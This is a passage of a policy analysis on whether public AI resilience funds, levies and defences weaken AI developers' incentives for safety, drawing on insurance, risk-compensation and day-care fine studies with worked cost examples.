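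All three authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Kvist is its chief executive, according to the biographies in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article by the same three. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million. AIUC develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance, so a new mutual could well become a customer. Trout discloses that he is a research fellow at AIUC, and says that he finished the research behind his 2025 paper before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the evidence from other industries than to the authors' optimism, though they do not make the argument wrong.

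Their best precedent is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only members of the institute and uses its inspections in setting premiums. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. But federal regulators were also inspecting plants and could revoke their licences, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the mutual.

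The nuclear industry's history also suggests that shared costs are not enough to make rivals watch each other. Since 1975, federal law has required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than the first layer of insurance covers. Yet Trout notes that the operators created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island. Their ordinary liability insurance did not prevent that accident either.

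Rivals with a shared reputation may also prefer to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle. In another case, the institute forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damning information to the federal regulator. Without an outside regulator, the institute might have had much less power over that company.

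A government resilience fund that paid claims could easily create the same moral hazard as a mutual but lack the mutual's inspectors. Its officials would lose no money of their own if claims rose. If the law required every developer to pay in and promised cover in return, the fund also could not turn away a reckless developer. A legislature that wanted the fund to pay claims would need to let it inspect developers and penalise those that failed inspection.

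### Expecting a rescue

Developers may expect the government to pay for a disaster even if nobody creates a fund. When this expectation makes them less careful, economists call it "charity hazard". The government might rescue the company, help its victims, send emergency teams or offer cheap loans. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse such help after a large enough disaster, particularly in an industry they consider vital to the economy or national security.

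A rescue is far from certain. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received little charity, although they initially relied on the government's emergency services and money. An AI disaster might also turn the public against the industry and bring strict regulation instead of a bailout.

Whether a fund makes developers less careful depends on how likely they already think a government bailout is. The firm in the example does safety work only if it expects to bear at least $500 million of damages. If it thinks the government has a 50% chance of paying the whole $800 million, it expects to bear only $400 million and does no safety work, so a fund that promises to pay everything can't reduce its care any further. If it puts the chance at 20%, it expects to bear $640 million and does the work, but would stop if a fund promised to pay everything.

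A fund with strict terms could make developers more careful. Suppose the law made developers pay the first $600 million of any claim and let the fund cover only the rest. A firm that had been counting on a rescue would resume its safety work if it believed the government would stick to those terms.

The United States has had mixed results with explicit government cover. The government backed private insurance for nuclear accidents and, after the attacks of September 2001, for terrorism. Trout says private companies took on more of the risk in both cases because they knew what the government would cover. But both schemes charged roughly flat rates, and the terrorism scheme charged only after a loss. Trout cites evidence that the terrorism scheme made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other rich countries did. Concern about the same problem led the government to phase out its cover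 for nuclear operators and make the industry share more of the cost.

The bank funds suggest that a working fund can change behaviour more than the prospect of one. In Nebraska and South Dakota, depositors did not move their money when the first laws passed, but they did once the funds were running. This may be weak evidence about rescues, since those depositors had no particular reason to expect one beforehand.

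A developer that had paid into a fund for ten years could argue that it had earned some help, and ministers would have money ready to spend. So an open-ended fund would probably strengthen the expectation of a rescue. A fund that made developers pay a large first share of their losses could weaken that expectation, but the government would have to enforce the rule against a company it might badly want to save.

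### Which spending pays a developer's bills

Most proposed resilience fund spending would not cause moral hazard in this way, because public defences don't change the share of any damage that the developer has to pay for. For example, a developer has no obligation to send an engineer to a water company, so a fund that sends one isn't covering any of the developer's costs.

Compensation from a fund makes a developer less careful only if it replaces money the developer would otherwise have had to pay. If a hospital could never prove which model an attacker used, the developer would not expect to pay it anything, so a grant to the hospital doesn't reduce the developer's incentive to take care. A fund can also send a team to restore a bank's systems without weakening that incentive, as long as it bills the developer for any work the developer would have had to pay for.

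Some spending falls between defending the public and covering the developer's losses. Anthropic's suggested reserve of spare equipment for electricity grids is a public defence when the fund buys it. But if an attack destroys a grid operator's hardware and the fund replaces it for free, the operator may have less to claim from the developer. The fund could keep the developer from benefiting by charging it for the parts whenever it was liable for the attack.

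## When better public defences lead developers to take less care

If public defences halve the harm from an incident, preventing one is worth half as much, both to society and to the developer. Taking somewhat less care is therefore a sensible response to better protection, but a developer that pays for only part of the harm may reduce its care too much.

Suppose a resilience fund buys defences that cut the harm from an incident in the running example from $2,000 million to $900 million. The firm still expects to pay 40% of the harm, now $360 million. The table gives the new costs in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the defences. The lowest figure in each cost column is in bold.

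| Safety spending | Chance of an incident | Society's total cost | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | **36** |
| 20 | 6% | **74** | 41.6 |
| 40 | 4% | 76 | 54.4 |
| 60 | 3.2% | 88.8 | 71.5 |
| 80 | 2.8% | 105.2 | 90.1 |

The best level of safety spending for society falls from $40 million to $20 million, because the second $20 million would now prevent only $18 million of expected harm. The firm was already spending $20 million and ideally would continue, but that spending now saves it only $14.4 million in damages, so it stops. Stopping saves the firm $20 million but adds $36 million to the expected harm.

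Expected harm still falls, from $120 million to $90 million. If the firm had kept up its safety work, it would have fallen to $54 million, so the firm's reaction cancels more than half of the reduction. Even with the firm's savings included, the defences are worth $50 million to society instead of $66 million. A government that paid $55 million for them, assuming that the firm would not react, would be paying more than they are worth.

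A weaker defence can increase expected harm. The firm stops its safety work once it expects to pay less than $500 million, which happens when the harm drops below $1,250 million. If the defences cut the harm only to $1,220 million, expected harm would rise slightly, to $122 million. The firm would keep its $20 million, but everyone else would be a little worse off.

Better defences can also lead the firm to release more models. Each release used to cost it $68 million in safety work and expected damages, and now costs $36 million, so it will release a model that earns $50 million, which it would previously have shelved. That model does $90 million of expected harm. If the firm releases it alongside its usual model, total expected harm is $180 million, compared with $120 million before the fund bought defences.

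These results depend on how much of the harm the firm expects to pay for. A firm that expects to pay 20% spends nothing on safety with or without the defences, so the defences reduce its expected harm from $200 million to $90 million without making it less careful. A firm that expects to pay 60% cuts its safety spending from $40 million to $20 million, which is the cut society would want. The firm whose expected share falls between these two cuts its safety spending too much.

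### Fewer losses or smaller ones

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of reducing a risk. "Self-protection" makes a loss less likely, as a lock does, and "self-insurance" makes it smaller, as a sprinkler does. The developer's safety work in the example is self-protection. The public defences the fund buys could be self-protection, such as filters that stop 55% of attacks, or self-insurance, such as backup systems that reduce the damage from every attack by 55%.

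Both kinds of defence would have the same effect on the firm. Without them, it minimises its safety spending plus expected damages, x + p(x)D. If defences of either kind leave a fraction k of the expected damages, it minimises x + kp(x)D and stops adding to safety spending where −p′(x)D = 1/k. With k at 0.45, the last dollar of safety work has to prevent $2.22 of the damages expected without the defences, instead of $1.

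### What drivers did with safer cars

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. From 1966, American regulations required seat belts and other safety devices in every new vehicle. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that drivers took more risks after the rules took effect. He said in a later interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*) that the rules had caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. He now calls the study "primitive", and says his critics accept that drivers respond to such rules and dispute only the size of the response.

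According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), the claim is that the rules saved people inside cars but more people outside them died. This version of the claim is more relevant to AI, because a developer's failures mostly hurt outsiders.

Most of the later evidence on seat belts suggests the offset from riskier driving is small. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the federal road safety agency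 assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that last study and extended its data to cover 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5–9%. In the main estimates, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles did not detectably change. They rose in a few alternative estimates, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so a small effect remains possible.

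Studies of other safety devices have given Peltzman more support. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Mannering, Maheshri and Winston, 2006) studied airbags and antilock brakes, and allowed for cautious drivers being more likely to buy them. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

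The result from motor racing is similar. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that on average the safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance of dying in a crash, the kind of risk that damage-limiting defences reduce.

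An AI developer is probably more like a racing driver than a commuter, because it is competing and benefits from going faster. But a racing driver gets the full benefit of a safer car, while a developer benefits from a hospital's defences only to the extent that it would otherwise have had to pay for the hospital's losses.

### Building behind levees

Flood levees are a closer comparison in one way, because they are usually a public defence. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas. The effect lasted for decades but faded. This is a rise in activity level, because more houses stand on the floodplain even though each one is safer. If a protected area ends up with twice as many houses, the levee has to cut the expected damage to each one by more than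 half before total losses fall.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a national study, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, which combined data on thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the land behind it than in the surrounding county. They also found some evidence that government regulation may have gradually reversed the effect. However, officials may have built levees where they expected towns to grow, which would make the levees' effect look larger than it was.

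People behind levees also buy less insurance. In *Levees*, Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) studied 165 levees and found that household flood insurance fell by 20% after construction. They estimate that total spending on insurance fell by $1.9 billion. A new levee doesn't lower insurance prices or relax the requirement to buy insurance until the federal emergency agency accredits it. Accreditation made no further difference to how much insurance households bought, so they seem to have been responding to the levee itself.

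Insurance pays for flood damage without preventing it, so dropping it is not quite the same as taking less care. But households without insurance are exposed to the floods that levees cannot stop. When water flows over a levee, losses can equal or exceed what they would have been without the levee. Vinnakota and Ziff also cite qualitative evidence that homeowners systematically misunderstand this remaining risk.

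Successful protection may make such mistakes more likely. According to ProgramBusiness' *New Research Maps How Public Flood Protections Shape Private Preparedness*, a survey of 3,770 Austrian households showed that people prepare less after a period without floods, even if the scientific estimate of the risk has not changed. The researchers' model suggests that public flood defences can also reduce preparedness by making floods rarer.

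AI developers could make the same mistake if public defences stopped most ordinary attacks but not the worst ones. Suppose the firm in the example believes that the defences have cut the harm from an incident to $900 million, when the true figure is $1,500 million. So it stops its safety work, and expected harm rises to $150 million. If it had known the true figure, it would have continued the work, and expected harm would have fallen to $90 million.

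Governments can discourage building on risky land by withdrawing support. The US federal government stopped paying for infrastructure, disaster aid and flood insurance on one set of coastal lands. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* finds that this can be a cost-effective way to prevent over-development. Withdrawing support would be a poor remedy for carelessness by AI developers, because removing a hospital's cyber defences would harm its patients. Rules on what developers may release would be a better remedy, similar to the land-use rules that seem to have weakened the levee effect.

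### Defences as a reason to release a model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the main academic case for public defences against AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". In the example, that definition gives the $54 million figure, for a firm that carries on as before.

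But Bernardi and colleagues also hope that adaptation will change what developers release. Developers can now reduce the risk of biological attack by restricting what their models say about viruses, but this also hinders students and researchers. A society with good defences could allow more uses like theirs and tolerate more open release of model weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. On this view, some loosening of restrictions is a benefit of defences, and it often will be. It is a benefit when the extra use is worth more than the harm that remains, which is not the case for the $50 million model above.

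They also recommend releasing models in stages, to give society time to adapt. If that time is used to improve public defences, care and defences can strengthen each other. In the earlier example of the developer whose model is very good at finding software flaws, a three-month delay would cost it $200 million and cut the chance of a $20 billion attack from 4% to 2%. If it expects to bear 40% of the damage, waiting saves it only $160 million, less than the delay costs, so it releases at once. But if a fund's engineers could use those three months to fix enough systems that an attack would do only $8 billion of damage, waiting would cut expected damage from $800 million to $160 million. That would save the developer $256 million, so it would wait.

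If the engineers had finished the same repairs before the developer made its decision, waiting would have saved the developer only $64 million. A fund can therefore encourage delay if its defences depend on early warning or early access to a model, and discourage it if they will be in place regardless.

Defences that help investigators could also encourage developers to take more care. Bernardi and colleagues suggest watermarks and tools for identifying AI content, which could help show where advanced systems had been used. If such tools made lawsuits easier, so that the firm in the table expected to pay for 60% of the harm instead of 40%, it would resume its $20 million of safety work.

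Anthropic tried something like a staged release in 2026. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited access to a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations so they could secure their software (discussed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The defensive work was accompanied by a delay before general release, but it may also have made the company more willing to release in June.

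Other researchers present resilience as an alternative to restricting release. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that strict government limits on releasing models would be burdensome and would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spend the effort on defending schools, hospitals and power grids, though they accept that good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. If legislators accepted the wider argument, better defences could lead developers to take less care by making safety rules seem less necessary, even if no developer had changed its view of the risk.

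OpenAI's charitable arm is already paying for defences voluntarily. Wojciech Zaremba described its resilience programme, which was finalising more than $130 million in grants, in an essay published in Chinese as *AI 时代的韧性* ("Resilience in the Age of AI"). OpenAI's early team thought that making AI benefit society was mostly a matter of alignment, the technical problem of making systems do what people intend. Zaremba still considers alignment crucial, but now sees it as only part of what is needed. This could suggest a shift of effort away from the models themselves, though model safety is one of the programme's four initial areas. He does not present the grants as a reason to release anything sooner.

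The clearest evidence of risk compensation would be that a developer planned to withhold a model, then released it because public defences had improved. Neither Project Glasswing nor OpenAI's programme provides such evidence.

### When rivals are racing

Competition can make a small improvement in safety backfire. Suppose developer A would gain $100 million by releasing a powerful model, but would lose $1,000 million if the model caused an incident. At a 12% chance of an incident, the expected loss is $120 million, so A holds the model back. Public defences then cut the chance to 8% and the expected loss to $80 million, so A releases it. A's rival, B, has a similar model and faces the same potential loss, but would gain only $60 million by releasing, so it would still wait if A did. Once A has released, B would lose customers by waiting. This raises the value of release to $90 million for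 B, which is more than its expected loss, so B releases its model too.

If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident has risen from zero to about 15%. Better defences that cut the risk from each model to 2% would reduce this chance to about 4%. Society also gets two useful models it would not otherwise have had, so even the riskier outcome could be worthwhile if the models were valuable enough.

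Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect in a formal model of states racing to deploy risky technology. When the rivals are holding back the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. If the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is nearly as capable as the leader, it will cut corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Companies usually have less at stake than hostile states, and the model concerns safer technology, not better-protected hospitals. But a developer deciding whether to release would respond to safer technology and better-protected hospitals in much the same way if both reduced its expected loss by the same amount.

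*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests the same about companies. It describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Public defences that reduced a high risk to a moderate one might therefore remove a reason for restraint.

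An experiment with human participants suggests that falling behind also leads people to take less care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved them forward faster, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Public defences don't change who is behind, so a trailing developer might cut corners with or without them. But the setback fell only on the person who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people respond when someone else protects the potential victims.

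### If society needs the defences anyway

Supporters of public defences can reply that society needs them whatever any one developer does. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues note that training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also note that some developers release models without safeguards, users can remove safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal models. They therefore treat resilience as a backup for when safeguards fail.

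This is a good reason to build the defences, and it also makes risk compensation less important. Suppose four developers release similar models, and only one spends anything on safety. Before the fund acts, the three careless developers each cause $200 million of expected harm and the careful one causes $120 million, for a total of $720 million. With the defences in place, the total would be $324 million if the careful developer kept spending on safety and $360 million if it stopped. Stopping would therefore cancel only about a tenth of the reduction, compared with more than half when it was the only developer.

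Even if the reply is right, the careful developer's work is still worth doing, since it would prevent $36 million of harm for $20 million. The reply is also weaker for the most advanced models, because a single developer may control nearly all the risk from a new capability for the few months before rivals catch up. By taking less care in response to better defences, that developer could again cancel much of their benefit.

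## When a charge is treated as the price of doing harm

In the calculations so far, developers took less care because a fund changed the losses they expected. A payment might also reduce care without changing those losses, if managers come to see the harm as something they have paid for. The best-known evidence for this comes from parents who picked up their children late.

### The late parents of Haifa

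*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their child. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, picked at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

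The fine was small compared with the 1,400 shekels a month that parents paid for each child, the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned, and the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Parents paid it to the centre's owner with their monthly bill, and the teacher who had stayed late got nothing extra.

The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

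| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First four weeks of the fine | All twelve weeks of the fine | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that charged parents for it, and it stayed high after the charge ended. It rose at all six of these centres, so one or two unusual centres can't explain the result.

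Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They collected no data in the United States, but they point out that many American day-care centres charge much more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

### Buying lateness, or learning that it was safe

One explanation is that the fine changed how parents thought of the teacher's extra time. Before the fine, they may have seen it as a kindness they should not abuse. Afterwards they could see it as a service, and feel free to buy as much as they wanted. This explains why lateness rose, but it explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended only if parents went on thinking of the teacher's time as a commodity.

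Gneezy and Rustichini support this explanation with another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part. Some were also promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, while others were promised nothing extra. The people promised 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have made people see the task as a bad deal.

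The other explanation is that parents learned something about the owner from the fine. Before it, they didn't know whether she would expel a child for repeated lateness or at most charge a little money, so they were careful not to provoke her. A 10-shekel fine suggested that she was mild, and being late was worth more than 10 shekels to many of them. Cancelling the fine did not make her seem any stricter. This explains why lateness rose and why it stayed high after the fine was cancelled. It also explains why lateness took a few weeks to reach its new level, since parents would have tested the owner's patience gradually.

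A third possibility is that parents hurried less because they expected others to be late too, since a teacher who is already staying for one child loses little by staying for another. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the change was mainly in parents' information or in their sense of duty.

### What each explanation predicts for a levy

If the information explanation is right, a levy weakens care only when developers had feared something worse. AI developers are in a similar position to the Haifa parents, because nobody knows how courts and governments would treat the company responsible for the first AI catastrophe. Suppose the firm in the running example thinks severe treatment, which would make it pay $1,200 million, is as likely as lenient treatment, which would make it pay $400 million. It expects to pay $800 million on average, so it spends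 $20 million on safety. If a small levy convinces it that the government is lenient, it expects to pay only $400 million and stops spending on safety. But if the same levy comes in a strict law that convinces it the government is severe, it expects to pay $1,200 million and raises its safety spending to $40 million.

The purchase explanation predicts that a levy could make developers less careful even if they knew exactly what the courts would do. In the opening example, consider the case where a delay would cost the developer $200 million but save it only $100 million in expected losses. It waits only if its managers are willing to give up at least $100 million to avoid arming attackers. Suppose they would give up $150 million, but paying the levy makes them feel half as strongly about it. They would then give up only $75 million, so they release the model. Managers who would have given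 up $300 million would still give up $150 million, so they would wait. The levy would therefore change decisions only where managers' concern about arming attackers narrowly outweighed the lost profit.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. A legislature could address the information problem by stating clearly that payment leaves all other legal duties in place, and by enforcing those duties. That would have much less effect on managers who had stopped feeling that the harm was wrong.

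### Attempts to repeat the result

In a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) observed ten centres over 18 weeks, six of which fined late parents 10 shekels, the same amount as in the first study. This time the researchers recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again in the centres with the fine, and rose further after they cancelled it.

Late arrivals increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. This fits the purchase explanation slightly awkwardly, because if guilt had been holding parents back, one might expect the largest increase among the most punctual families, who presumably felt the most guilt about being late. But those families may have had no reason to be late, perhaps because a parent worked nearby. If AI developers behaved similarly, a levy would mostly affect those already taking shortcuts on safety.

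The surveys in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, suggest the opposite. They presented the day-care study as short written scenarios to people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and their answers did not show the change in moral attitudes that the purchase explanation requires. A companion survey about reporting income for tax gave a similar result.

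The surveys could miss a real effect because people asked to imagine a fine may assume it would deter them, as most people would have predicted for the Haifa parents. Respondents also have no real teacher to feel guilty about and no real owner whose patience they can test. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against the Haifa result, which came from counting actual late arrivals, though they are better evidence against the idea that any fine automatically makes people feel less guilty.

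Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup tested the purchase explanation more directly in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019). They paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. In one version, breaking the agreement cost nothing. In the second, the person had to pay the partner a small amount, and in the third, an amount in proportion to the extra work. On average, people did the same amount of work in all three versions.

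That average combined opposite reactions. The researchers had measured how much each person cared about other people's interests as well as their own. When breaking the agreement cost them money, the more selfish people did more of the work. The more considerate people did less, apparently because paying their partner made it seem acceptable to break the agreement. A company contains both kinds of people, so a levy could make its finance director more careful and its safety staff less careful, or have no visible effect overall.

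In a final version of the experiment, people who broke the agreement had to pay the experimenter instead of the partner. The considerate people then did more of the work. They could no longer think of the payment as a deal with the person they had let down, so they seem to have seen it as a penalty.

This is encouraging for a levy, because developers would pay a fund rather than the people their models might harm. But it depends on what the fund does. A compensation fund that passes the money to victims looks more like paying the partner. A fund that buys firewalls for hospitals is somewhere in between, since it helps protect possible victims but doesn't compensate any. A levy also differs from the payment to the experimenter because a developer owes it even if it has broken no agreement.

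### When a public body has to pay

A company may react more like another organisation with a budget than like a parent. Norway has tried charges of two very different strengths on its municipalities, which provide nursing homes and home care, while the state runs the hospitals. If a municipality has no place for an elderly patient who is ready to leave hospital, the patient stays there, and a sicker person may have to wait for the bed.

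From 1999, Norwegian hospitals could choose to charge a municipality for each day of delay after a patient had waited ten days. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2008), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, studied a change in the areas that two large hospitals served, which moved some municipalities from a hospital that charged for delays to one that did not, and moved others in the opposite direction. Delays fell where the charge was removed and rose where it was introduced. The researchers concluded that the charge had weakened municipalities' own motivation to help.

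A plausible alternative is that the hospital that did not charge was better at working with municipalities. An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Long Term Care and Hospital Length of Stay for Elderly Patients* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2007), gives this some support. It found that among patients who had come from home and needed a place in an institution, stays were about 8% shorter where a hospital coordinator dealt with municipalities. Formal contracts between hospitals and municipalities made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the ten-day delay had made the charge too weak to matter.

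In 2012 the Norwegian government made the charge compulsory, raised it to 4,000 kroner a day and applied it from the first day. *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking* (Kverndokk and Melberg, 2016) found that the days patients spent waiting in hospital fell by 58% within a year, from 128,157 to 53,581. Hospitals also began to declare patients ready to leave sooner, and they reported 94% more patients as ready. This would normally have increased waiting days, so municipalities probably sped up even more than the 58% fall suggests.

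Besides introducing the charge, the government moved 560 million kroner from hospital budgets to municipalities so that they could care for these patients. *Coordination between primary and secondary care* reports that one hospital billed for only 60% of the extra days, partly because its records were poor. Smaller charges achieved less in other countries. Kverndokk and Melberg report that Denmark's charge, about half of Norway's, had a limited effect. In England, most hospitals chose not to collect a charge of £100 a day, and there was little evidence that it helped.

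Norway's experience suggests that a charge can do good if it is strong enough, though a weak one can do harm, as Gneezy and Rustichini also expected for parents. But a levy on AI developers needs to be more than large, because a Norwegian municipality could avoid the charge by finding a patient a bed, whereas a developer cannot reduce a flat levy by delaying a dangerous model.

### Why paper mills cleaned up

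Fines on American paper mills had the opposite effect to the one in Haifa. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, examined monthly water pollution reports from 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. About half of that effect had worn off by the second year.

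Most of the improvement came from mills that the regulator had not fined. They responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, which suggests that they had learned how willing the regulator was to punish them. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward relied on the mills' own reports, so some of the apparent improvement could have been false reporting. They looked for signs of this, for example by checking whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found none.

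The information explanation can account for both the mills and the parents. Regulators rarely punished violations, so a fine showed managers that their regulator was stricter than they had thought. The parents had feared that the owner might expel their child, so a small fine showed them that the owner was more lenient than they had thought. On this view, the effect of a payment depends on how it compares with the treatment people had expected.

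A developer that sees a careless rival fined learns that officials can detect carelessness and are willing to punish it. A levy on every large developer would show only that officials can collect money. A legislature that wants developers to fear enforcement would have to fine the careless ones in addition to charging the levy.

It's harder to say how large technology companies respond to fines. Regulators alleged further violations by Facebook after its $5 billion settlement, but nobody knows what the company would have done without the penalty. A paper mill has a numerical limit for each pollutant and reports its emissions every month, so researchers can count violations before and after a fine. Researchers have no similar count of careless decisions to release an AI model. The mills show that companies can become more careful after a fine, but the result may not carry over to AI development,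 where carelessness is much harder to see.

### The difference between a price and a sanction

In "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as money owed for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, explains that a price usually rises gradually with the amount of harm, so people weigh causing a little more harm against paying a little more money. With a sanction, the cost jumps as soon as someone crosses the line into what is forbidden. If the jump is large enough, nearly everyone stays on the right side, so their behavior depends on where the line is.

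In the running example, the firm's total expected cost under liability alone is $68 million if it spends $20 million on safety and $72 million if it spends $40 million. If the law requires it to spend $40 million and is certain to impose a $50 million penalty for spending less, the firm complies. Doubling the penalty to $100 million would not change what the firm spends, but raising the requirement to $60 million would make it spend $60 million.

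A penalty of $3 million, the most that New York's act allows for a repeated violation, would not make complying the cheaper choice. The firm could spend $20 million, pay the penalty and face a total cost of $71 million, $1 million less than if it complied. It could therefore treat the penalty as a price, although lawyers would call it a sanction. Managers might still comply if they thought it wrong to break the law or feared the publicity.

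Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. For AI, officials will probably know more about some basic precautions than about the expected harm from a particular model. They can reasonably require a developer to test a powerful model before release and protect it from theft, even if they don't know whether the chance of a serious attack is 2% or 4%. So it seems sensible to forbid the release of untested models and use charges only for the risk that remains after testing.

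By Cooter's definitions, a levy is a price, since a developer owes it for a lawful activity whatever its intentions. Cooter also classes strict liability as a price, because a company has to pay for the harm however careful it was. Negligence liability is a sanction, since a court has to find that the company fell short of its duty. Anyone who opposes a levy because pricing harm makes it seem acceptable should have the same worry about strict liability. But strict liability at least gives the company a financial reason to prevent the harm, which could make up for some loss of conscience.

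Punishment can also show how strongly a society disapproves. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, describes how courts express anger and indignation through their words and penalties, and argues that this signals commitment and helps people know what to expect. Billing a developer for an annual levy expresses no such disapproval. If a legislature replaced possible punishment with a levy of equal expected cost, the developer's finances might look the same, but its managers would no longer risk hearing a judge condemn them.

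### The objection to selling permission

Some people object to charges for harm even when the charges work. In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), the political philosopher Robert Goodin compared green taxes to the indulgences the Church once sold to shorten a sinner's punishment after death. In the summary given by *Market Based Solutions*, such taxes amount to "selling rights to destroy nature", and one objection is that the government is selling something it doesn't own. Applied to AI, the objection would be that the safety of hospital patients doesn't belong to the government, so it has no right to take a company's money in return for letting the company endanger them.

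Economists reply that charges achieve a given level of protection at the lowest total cost. Fullerton (2001) explains that when polluters pay for each unit of emissions, each polluter will make every reduction that costs less than the charge. An economist could add that almost every rule permits some harm. A factory that stays within its pollution limit usually pays nothing for what it still emits, and it isn't obvious why permission to pollute should be more acceptable when it is free.

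This is a good defence of a charge that falls as a company does less harm, but it does not apply to a flat levy. Goodin's objection largely does not apply to a flat levy either, if the levy gives developers no new permission. The government is then collecting money for a public service, much as it does with other taxes, rather than selling developers anything.

The objection is much stronger against a levy that buys immunity from lawsuits. The government would be selling the victims' right to compensation, probably without asking them, and would keep the money unless the fund paid them. This would be objectionable even if developers remained as careful as before.

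Putting a price on something may also affect people who never pay it. In *The Limits of Commodification Arguments*, Gold describes a way that people who trade a good could debase it for others, but argues that this may apply only to a limited range of goods. If it applied to AI risk, a levy on the largest developers might make smaller, exempt developers feel less guilty about releasing a dangerous model. No experiment described here has tested that.

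### How closely a levy resembles the fine

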